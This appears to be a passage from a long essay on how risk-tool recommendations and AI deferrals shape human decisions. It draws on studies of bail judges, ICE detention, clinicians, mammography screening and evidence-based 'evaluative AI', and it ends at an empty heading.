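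A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 kept the same checklist and added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the recommendation for lenient bail would have had to cover only scores below 4 instead of all scores below 14.

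Albright used the law to test two theories. If recommendations only inform, nothing should change, because judges could already hear the risk levels. If recommendations also shield judges from blame, lenient bail should become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stay the same for high-risk ones. A judge who releases someone on the legislature's advice can point to the legislature if the release goes wrong. As Albright put it in McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

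This cover is valuable to judges because the public sees only one of their two kinds of mistake. McKay describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges, who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. The bail decision was a mistake if he would have come to court anyway, but nobody can check that, whereas everybody could have seen a crime he committed after being released.

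The data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Albright left out minor offences for which the same law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, since these could have changed the mix of people coming before judges.

One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants over the same period. This cancels out anything that affected all defendants equally, such as a general shift in judges' attitudes. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, an increase of about 50% over the starting rate of 31%.

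The other method looks only at defendants near the line, where someone with 13 points got a recommendation and someone with 14 points did not. After the law, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the line than just above it. Part of this gap arose because defendants just above the line had the label "high risk" and more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both were also true before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

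The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring, so those judges began receiving both a prediction and a recommendation. Albright estimated how common this was by comparing defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who got the same recommendation. The label alone made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40% for these marginal cases.

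| Estimate | Defendants covered | Rise in lenient bail | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | All low and moderate risk | 15 points | About 50% |
| Comparison at the line | Near the moderate–high line | 6.2 points | About 40% |
| Same, allowing for ignored risk levels | Near the moderate–high line | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30–40% |

The 50% and the 30–40% describe different groups of defendants, so the gap between them does not measure how much of the effect came from judges hearing risk levels for the first time. The range of 4.6 to 6.2 points is also less precise than it looks, because it was calculated as if the underlying estimates were exact, even though Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

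In a simpler and more persuasive check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so hearing the label should have made little difference. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results make it very unlikely that the recommendation worked only by informing judges about risk. They are weaker evidence that it gave judges cover. A law that names a default may convince some judges that leniency is right, and a busy judge might follow the default to avoid the small nuisance of giving a reason for an override. Court records don't show judges' motives, but Albright cites some anecdotes consistent with cover, including judges in New York City who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

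The law did much less to reduce the number of people in jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised it by 37. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its old level. The median judge still required money from nearly two thirds of the defendants covered by the recommendation. One likely reason the two studies differ is that many defendants who are asked for money pay it, so some of those who gained from lenient bail would have been released anyway.

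Stevenson and Doleac also mention that risk tools can give "political cover" to judges who want to be lenient, but their second example shows that this doesn't always work. Virginia introduced a tool in the early 2000s to recommend low-risk, non-violent offenders for alternatives to prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders who received an alternative went from 34% to 33%.

### When release recommendations disappeared

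On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped its risk tool from recommending release. Officers use the tool when deciding whether to detain people who face deportation. Before the change, it could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE's stated purpose, quoted in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), was to "better align" its processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement.

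*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made shortly before and after officers stopped receiving release recommendations. Releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, even though officers had overridden the release recommendation well over half the time. They had almost never overridden a recommendation to detain.

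The study also offers some evidence of a penalty for going against advice. After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release people whom the tool had recommended detaining. An officer who expects to be overruled has little reason to go against the tool. ICE officers answer to their supervisors in a way that judges don't, which may be why they followed recommendations to detain much more consistently than judges did.

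ICE altered the flight-risk scores on the same day, so Hausman could not separate the effect of the tool's changed predictions from that of its changed recommendations. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. Attitudes in the agency may have been shifting as well. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examined more than 33,000 cases from the New York area and found that officers there had begun to dissent from the tool in February 2017, four months before the change. A gradual shift would not explain a sudden drop in June, but it does suggest that the new software partly formalised what some officers were already doing.

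The case also involved more than withholding a recommendation. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, so most people who would once have had a release recommendation got a detention recommendation instead. Their officers lost the protection from blame that a release recommendation had given them, and also came under pressure to detain. If the tool had made no recommendation, officers would have lost that protection without the added pressure, and releases would probably have fallen by less.

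### Judges before an election

If people follow recommendations partly out of fear of blame, they should follow them more closely when under greater scrutiny. Elections allow a test of this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared judges facing a competitive partisan election with colleagues who were not. Just before the vote, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

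The sample contains 38,953 bail hearings, but only 17 of the 55 judges faced re-election. According to Angelova and colleagues, the algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges normally released about two thirds of those defendants, so they could have followed its detention recommendations much more often.

The timing fits the model well. The algorithm's advice was no more informative in the weeks before an election, but releasing someone against that advice was more dangerous for the judge if the release went badly. In the earlier example, an election that raised the penalty from 2 to 6 would lower the judge's cutoff from 1/6 to 1/10.

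But judges may have been getting tougher in general. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges sentence more harshly as re-election approaches, and high-risk defendants are the obvious people to treat more harshly, with or without an algorithm's recommendation. To rule this out, a study would need to include judges who faced re-election but saw no recommendations.

The extra obedience also hardly changed misconduct before trial, although detaining more high-risk people should have reduced missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. It seems to have led them to protect their own position by detaining defendants whom they would have released a few months earlier or later.

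### Undue pressure and useful cover

A recommendation to be cautious increases the blame a person can expect for taking a risk, and a recommendation to take the risk can reduce it. So when the tool makes no recommendation, the person's loss depends on which one it would have given and on how much blame the person already expects.

Suppose again that the error costs are 1 and 3, so the public wants a cutoff of 1/4. One judge shares the public's view of the costs. Another is up for election and expects voters to add 6 to the cost of any bad release. Suppose also that a "release" recommendation removes all of this extra blame, and a "jail" recommendation adds the usual penalty of 2 for a bad release. If we ignore any information in the recommendation, the highest risk each judge will accept is as follows.

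| On the screen | Judge who shares the public's costs | Judge who fears the voters |
|---|---|---|
| "Release" | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| No recommendation | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| "Jail" | 1/6 | 1/12 |

For the judge who weighs errors as the public does, withholding recommendations only helps, because it removes the undue pressure of a "jail" recommendation and brings the cutoff back to 1/4. For the judge who fears the voters, withholding a "jail" recommendation barely helps, and withholding a "release" recommendation removes the protection from blame that made a sensible risk bearable. McLaughlin and Spiess note that recommendations may improve decisions when the decision-maker and the designer already disagree about how bad each error is.

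Which judge is more typical depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, but some evidence suggests many judges are more cautious than they need to be. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that the judges who followed recommendations most closely released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, with no difference in reoffending. The two groups of judges may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests the extra releases were defensible.

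Cover can also protect decisions that are hard to defend. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Because these judges relied on scores, a tool that withholds its recommendation but still shows its prediction may leave some of this cover in place. A judge can easily quote a high score to defend jailing someone, but a moderate score is much less help in defending a release unless someone in authority has said that moderate risk is acceptable.

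This creates a problem for the advice that a tool should give no recommendation near the cutoff. In Kentucky, the recommendation made the largest relative difference there. Lenient bail rose by about 25% among defendants with no risk points, most of whom already got it, and by about 60% among those with 13 points, the highest score that still earned a recommendation. If the tool had returned "don't know" for everyone close to the cutoff, judges would have been free of pressure in those cases, but they would also have had no protection from blame where they most needed it. Defendants with 13 points would probably have kept roughly the 18% chance of lenient bail they had before the law.

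## How people interpret an AI's silence

Hiding a score near the cutoff helps only if the judge interprets the blank correctly. Developers who simulate selective prediction assume that people ignore a blank and decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in their study of breathless patients.

### An experiment on deferral

The researchers based 45 cases on real patients admitted to an American academic hospital with acute respiratory failure in 2017. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records and rated how likely each of three conditions was, and the researchers treated the average rating as the truth. The 259 clinicians came from hospitals in nine US states, and nearly all practised hospital medicine.

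Each clinician worked through nine cases online, judging how likely each condition was and choosing whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. They did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians were randomly assigned to see all of the model's scores, and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them.

The model produced 135 scores, three per patient, and the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose 28 to withhold. About nine in ten of these were wrong, and the rest were correct scores included to imitate an imperfect filter. Three of each clinician's six AI cases had at least one withheld score.

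The comprehension check gave clinicians three options. The two wrong ones were that the tool believed the patient had the condition and that it believed the patient did not. Clinicians could not continue until they picked the right one, so all 134 had endorsed the official meaning at least once.

The table covers only the conditions with one of those 28 scores.

| Outcome | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
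|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients wrongly left untreated (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients wrongly treated (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Wrong positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Rated difficulty, from 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Showing clinicians the wrong scores cut treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding those scores recovered 5 of the points, and the remaining gap from unaided decisions was not statistically significant. However, withholding removed almost all of the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives, so clinicians who had no score for a condition failed to treat it about as often as those who had a misleading one. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake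 for these patients.

The software still helped on the 107 mostly correct scores that everyone in the AI cases saw, where treatment accuracy rose from 76% unaided to 83% in the group with deferrals. Weighting the two sets of scores by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% with no AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferrals. A hospital could reasonably prefer deferrals, but the patients whose conditions went unscored would be worse off.

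### How strong the evidence is

Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and withholding brought clinicians' accuracy almost back to its unaided level. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The clearest evidence of harm is therefore the increase in untreated patients, which was significant but not the main outcome.

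The order of the cases is a bigger problem. The unaided cases always came first, and nobody did the later cases without AI. If clinicians became less inclined to treat as the survey went on, they would have left more patients untreated with or without deferrals. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this weakness, because assignment was random. But it shows only that withholding bad scores prevented false positives and did not prevent false negatives. It can't show that clinicians did worse than they would have without AI.

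The clinicians also read short written cases for a $50 gift card, with no patient at risk and no colleague to consult. A real filter would not have access to the true diagnoses. One that relied on the model's own confidence would let through more wrong scores and withhold more right ones, so withholding would probably help less on a ward. The filter's accuracy matters less for the false negatives, which depend on how people react to the message.

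The difficulty ratings rose as expected, but only slightly. Their low level overall is more striking. Clinicians rated these cases as barely difficult while getting more than a third of the treatment decisions wrong, so they seem unlikely to have noticed if a deferral was misleading them.

Previous experience with decision-support software may affect how clinicians respond to a deferral. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, false negatives rose from 30% unaided to 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35% to 37%. Perhaps experience teaches people not to treat a missing recommendation as a conclusion, in which case training could help. But only 37 of the experienced clinicians were in the deferral group, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be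 male and to be physicians. Profession probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because false negatives rose by about 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

### Silence as evidence

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, whatever they had ticked beforehand. Or the conditions with scores may have come to mind more easily, which psychologists call availability bias.

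Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much an AI's silence could change a doctor's estimate. Suppose that 30% of patients like this one have pneumonia, and that the doctor believes the AI stays silent on 20% of patients who have it and 40% of patients who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI would be silent on 60 of the 300 with pneumonia and 280 of the 700 without it. Of those 340 patients, 60 have pneumonia, so the probability falls from 30% to about 18%.

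A drop of this size can change the treatment. If untreated pneumonia does three times as much harm as a needless course of antibiotics, the doctor should treat any patient whose risk is above 25%. This patient would have received antibiotics in a hospital without the software, but not here.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a doctor who believed they were 10% and 20% would also arrive at 18%. If the rates were equal, the probability would stay at 30%, which is roughly what the comprehension check asked clinicians to assume. If the doctor swapped the original rates, believing the AI was silent on 40% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, the probability would rise to 46%.

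People can reasonably expect silence to mean that all is well, since smoke alarms work that way. So did older software that placed prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram. In AuntMinnie's *CARS report*, the researcher Eugenio Alberdi describes a study in which the absence of prompts made readers less likely to recall a woman for further tests. Because the software was silent when it found nothing, the readers' conclusion was sensible, but it was wrong when the software had missed a cancer.

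If doctors treat silence as a "no", they should answer "no" more often for all patients, including those without the condition, so false positives should fall and false negatives should rise. The diagnoses in the experiment fit this well, because wrong positive diagnoses fell by 7 points and missed diagnoses rose by 7. The treatments fit badly, since false positives hardly changed, so this explanation may be incomplete. A high score for heart failure also gives the doctor an explanation for the breathlessness, which makes pneumonia seem less necessary as a diagnosis. An experiment could separate the two effects by withholding all three scores for some patients, so that no rival diagnosis appears on the screen.

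### What a deferral actually indicates

Whether the doctor is wrong to feel reassured depends on how often the software is silent about sick patients compared with healthy ones. Clinicians rarely know these rates, and the software can be silent more often about sick patients, the opposite of what they expect.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on the task of detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed the condition. When set to defer about 10% of all scans, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A model that has seen few examples of a condition is seldom confident in detecting it.

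If 3.2% of a hospital's patients had a collapsed lung, a deferral from one of these systems would raise the probability that a given patient had one to between 12% and 16%. A radiologist who took the silence as mild reassurance would wrongly lower their estimate.

When the cases an AI defers are mostly of one kind, the imbalance can also affect people who infer nothing from the deferral itself. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, without feedback. Smooth galaxies made up a tenth, half or nine tenths of the pictures, depending on the group. People did worse on whichever kind was more common. They correctly identified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the two kinds were balanced and 62% when nearly all the galaxies were smooth.

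The likely reason is that people start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, as a student might after answering "B" to five exam questions in a row. In the lopsided groups, the longer someone had gone on giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, and amateurs sorting galaxies are a weak guide to radiologists, who know that most scans are healthy. But the result gives developers another reason not to treat a person's error rate as fixed when they train a system to defer, because that rate can depend on which other cases the system sends. Here the effect could even be the opposite of the one in the hospital experiment, since a reader with a long run of healthy scans might start to see disease that isn't there.

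### Wildlife photographs

An earlier experiment found that a deferral message helped. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Volunteers normally get about 96% of such photographs right, but a model had deferred on these 80, which often showed an animal that was tiny or half hidden. The researchers chose them so that the model's own guess was right for exactly half.

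Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that a deferred photograph was hard and so concentrated more, though the study did not record how long anyone looked.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the Serengeti experiment, each photograph came with only one question, so nothing else on the screen drew attention away from a deferral. In the hospital experiment, a breathless patient could have up to three conditions, and a missing score for one could appear beside a confident score for another. The main wildlife results also combine missed animals and false sightings into a single accuracy figure, which could hide a shift like the one in the hospital cases.

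The baselines also differ. Participants in the wildlife study had already practised with the AI when they saw photographs with no message, so "no message" was itself a kind of unexplained silence. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit deferral can be better than no message, but it doesn't compare either with working without AI.

Showing the model's prediction did more harm than good. On photographs where the prediction was wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 50.6% under the other displays. On photographs where it was correct, seeing it raised accuracy by 5.1 points over seeing no message. People needed less help with those photographs because the ones the model got right tended to be easy for people too.

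This supports withholding doubtful predictions, at least when they are as poor as these. The Serengeti model was no better than a coin toss on the photographs in the experiment, so hiding its guesses lost nothing useful. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) use a fact-checking experiment to arrive at a different policy. Their best policy lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and gives people the uncertain ones, with the AI's prediction fully disclosed. But once the AI was deciding the confident cases, showing people its predictions on the rest added a negligible benefit, so withholding them would have made little difference. The benefit may have been small partly because participants tended to give the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information.

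Bondi and colleagues warn that their result probably won't hold for every dataset or level of expertise. When they gave the survey to two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs, the deferral note helped both, but the displays otherwise affected them somewhat differently.

### Unmarked mammograms

Breast cancer screening offers evidence from real patients, on a far larger scale. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could use their ordinary software or a viewer with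 an AI system from the German company Vara. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer.

The system produces a tag or an alert only when its confidence is high. It tagged about 59% of examinations in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist. Another 1.5% were suspicious enough to trigger a "safety net". If the radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The remaining 39% got neither a tag nor an alert.

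An AI's silence can be a warning or a reassurance, depending on when it occurs. At the first look, an examination without a "normal" tag may be one the AI classified as uncertain or one it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with the tag, or about 0.1 per 1,000, and 1,659 among the 105,848 without it, or about 16 per 1,000. The average was 6.4 per 1,000, so a missing tag more than doubled the chance that a woman had a cancer the radiologists would find. If a radiologist then calls the examination normal, the absence of an alert is reassuring because it means the AI did not rate the images highly suspicious.

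After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. This is a good result for a system that gives no assessment of two in five examinations, but it doesn't show that withholding those assessments helped.

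Most of the gain seems to have come from the alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women. The total estimated gain was 1.0 per 1,000, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 1.7. That leaves little of the gain to come from anything else, and the effect on the unmarked examinations could have been positive, negative or zero.

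Eisemann and colleagues do not report how accurately radiologists read the unmarked examinations with the AI viewer compared with the ordinary one. The comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The researchers adjusted their analysis for this, and their checks suggest the correction worked for the overall result. But the correction doesn't explain why a radiologist used the AI viewer for one unmarked examination and not for another. In more than half of the AI group, only one of the two readers had used the AI viewer.

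Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal", 30 seconds on an unmarked one and 99 seconds on one in the safety net. The tags may have freed time for the uncertain cases, as the designers hoped. But the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the ordinary software, so nobody knows whether radiologists spent more or less time on the unmarked examinations than they otherwise would have.

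It will also take years of follow-up to learn how many cancers the radiologists missed. The Swedish randomised trial MASAI already has such results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). It counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled round. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in a control group of almost the same size, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring about AI in screening generally. But MASAI's system sorted women into single or double reading by risk and highlighted suspicious findings, so the trial did not test what happens when an AI leaves the uncertain cases blank.

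### The reason given for a silence

If people draw conclusions from an AI's silence, any explanation given with it should matter. A doctor could respond differently to a note that the X-ray is blurred, a note that doctors usually do better than the model on such cases, and no note at all.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested only one explanation for the AI's silence. They told participants that the AI would give a recommendation when it judged its input to be beneficial, and they refined the instructions with 360 other people until readers found them clear and credible. The computer actually chose at random which questions came without advice, so the silences carried no information about the questions. Anything participants read into the silences came from the instructions or their own assumptions.

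The same words and silences affected people differently depending on how they rated their own financial expertise. Those who rated it highly accepted 53.3% of later recommendations when the AI was sometimes silent, compared with 38.2% when it always gave advice. For everyone else the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The self-rated experts' confidence in the recommendations did not clearly rise, which gives little support to the idea that they found a selective adviser more credible when it did speak. The instructions alone don't seem to explain the result either, because the two groups of self-rated experts had accepted advice at similar rates until the first silence, although that comparison rests on few answers.

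In October 2026, Wolczynski and colleagues still left it to future research to test other explanations, such as an admission of uncertainty, or no explanation at all. The clinicians in the hospital study learned that a deferral could mean either thing, but not how often it meant each. Bayes' rule suggests testing a message that gives the share of deferred patients who turn out to have the condition. If this share was 30% for pneumonia, the same as for patients in general, doctors would have no reason to lower their estimate to 18%.

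In the collapsed lung example, the accurate message would be that about 14% of deferred patients have a collapsed lung, compared with 3% of all patients. That would correct the radiologist's mistake, but it would also be a prediction, which the system was supposed to withhold.

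## Deciding from evidence without a recommendation

Software that doesn't recommend a diagnosis can still show a doctor the evidence for and against one, such as a fever that suggests pneumonia and a blood test that suggests otherwise. The message "the model defers to you" gives the doctor nothing to reason with. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) argues for building software that provides evidence instead of recommendations, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

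Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and for and against any alternative you name, but never gives an answer. Most decision-support software works like Bluster, but when Miller put the choice to an audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

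In Miller's main example, a skin lesion could be any of seven conditions, and a diagnostic tool highlights three likely ones. The doctor picks one of them, basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change in colour count against it. The doctor can then check melanoma in the same way.

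The proposal rests partly on giving the person control over which options to examine. It also rests on research finding that experts often start with a hunch and then test it. In one study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A conventional recommendation is little help with that, since its explanation usually gives only the case in its favour.

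Miller intends evaluative AI for fairly important, infrequent decisions, when a person is accountable for the result and has time to think. Miller doubts it will reduce mental effort, and accepts that people who ignore a machine's explanations may ignore its evidence too.

### Weight of evidence

A tool of this kind needs some way to measure how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

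log [ P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h) ]

The fraction divides the probability of seeing the fact if the hypothesis is true by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A fact with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, one with a negative weight counts against it, and one with zero weight is irrelevant.

Suppose that 60% of breathless patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 20% of those without it. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives fever a weight of about 1.10 in favour of pneumonia. Suppose also that 30% of patients with pneumonia have a normal white cell count, compared with 75% of the others. That ratio is 0.4, which gives a weight of −0.92. A patient with both findings has a total of 0.18, so they nearly cancel out.

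Adding the total weight to the logarithm of the starting odds gives the logarithm of the new odds. If 30% of such patients have pneumonia, the fever alone raises the probability to 56%, and the normal blood count then lowers it to 34%. An evidence-only tool would show the two weights and leave the last step to the doctor. An AI's deferral can also have a weight, which was −0.69 for the doctor whose estimate of pneumonia fell from 30% to about 18%.

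Adding the weights works only if the facts are independent once you know whether the patient has the condition. Fever and a fast heartbeat tend to occur together, so adding both weights partly counts the same evidence twice. The software that Le and colleagues built assumes independence, and a doctor reading its bars would have to notice the overlap on their own.

Le and colleagues also allow for a person's own view of what matters. If an image model gives a large weight to the dense hair around a mole, a dermatologist who knows that hair is irrelevant can treat the weight as zero. This is an advantage over a bare recommendation such as "melanoma", which doesn't show how much the hair contributed, so the dermatologist can't correct for it.

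### Experiments on evaluative AI

Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights but not the prediction. The evaluative AI group could see the weights for all three prices, but no prediction. In experiments like this the decision is an answer, so a suggested answer is equivalent to a recommendation.

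| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer from the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Total time, minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the squared gap between people's stated confidence and the truth, so people score better by being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The evaluative AI group did significantly better than the other two groups, but still not well. A person who gave every answer a 50% likelihood would have scored 0.25.

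Le and colleagues call the second row of figures over-reliance and the third under-reliance. Two of the groups never saw a prediction, so for them the second row shows only how often they gave the same wrong answer as the model. Some of them would have done so without any help, because a house that misleads the model can also mislead people. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the 53% was due to the evidence.

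Le and colleagues also chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which is a harsh test of recommendations. Compared with the recommendation, full evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If those two figures stayed the same for a better model, and everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right answer, evidence would produce more correct answers than the recommendation only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time.

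Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used a model close to that line, which was right about 15 of the 20 people in the experiment's pool. The 375 participants, all in Germany, each estimated the chance that four of these people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and part-time work. Unlike the house-price study, this one had a group with no AI. It also measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt.

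| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per decision | Workload, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 | 0.264 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 | 0.275 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 | 0.270 |
| Evaluative AI (evidence on request) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 | 0.280 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but none of the differences in Brier score or workload were statistically significant. The differences in time were significant, with all three groups with evidence taking longer than the group with no AI and the group with only a recommendation.

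These results conflict with the house-price study much less than they seem to. Le and colleagues found that evidence was better than advice that was wrong half the time. Kornowicz found no sign that evidence was better than no AI, or than advice that was right three quarters of the time, and the rough calculation above would predict little difference at that level of accuracy. Kornowicz's experiment could also have missed a benefit as small as the one in the house-price study, because it had only four decisions per person and a sample size chosen to detect medium-sized effects.

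The results on time are easier to reconcile. In the house-price study, the people who got a recommendation also got a chart of evidence, so every group had charts to read. In Kornowicz's study, people with both a recommendation and evidence took as long as people with evidence alone. Reading the evidence seems to take the extra time, and removing the recommendation does not change it.

The way people got the evidence may matter too. Kornowicz's evaluative AI group had to click a button to see the evidence for each side, and only 63% opened both sides every time. Kornowicz chose this design because Miller wants people to decide what to look at and when. But someone who opens neither side works without AI, and someone who opens only one sees a one-sided case. The group shown all the evidence without clicking scored better on average, although the difference could be due to chance.

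### Learning from explanations

A person who works through the evidence might also get better at the task. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* with questions about which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Participants answered questions on each fact three times, first without help, then with help from a simulated AI, and finally without help again.

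Each score below is the share of the possible improvement that people made, so going from 60% to 70% correct counts as 0.25. The figures in brackets are for questions where the same people had no AI and learned only whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | Improvement during help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Same, but only after the person had answered | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
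| Explanation only | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but people learned only from the explanation without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result. When people saw a recommendation, they could get the right answer without thinking about the food.

Each row comes from a separate experiment with different people, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row. The AI was never wrong, so this is close to a best case for evidence. The explanation also nearly gave away the answer. If only one of the meals contains avocado, a person told that "avocados are a significant source of fat" needs only one short step to decide.

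That may be why the similar design in the house-price study did so badly. An explanation without a recommendation helps only if people can tell what it is evidence for, and in that study they saw bars for and against a price that the screen didn't name. They disagreed with 41% of the model's correct predictions. In a follow-up experiment with 95 new participants, written comments suggest that people often gave up on the bars and judged the house by its features.

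### Deciding before seeing the advice

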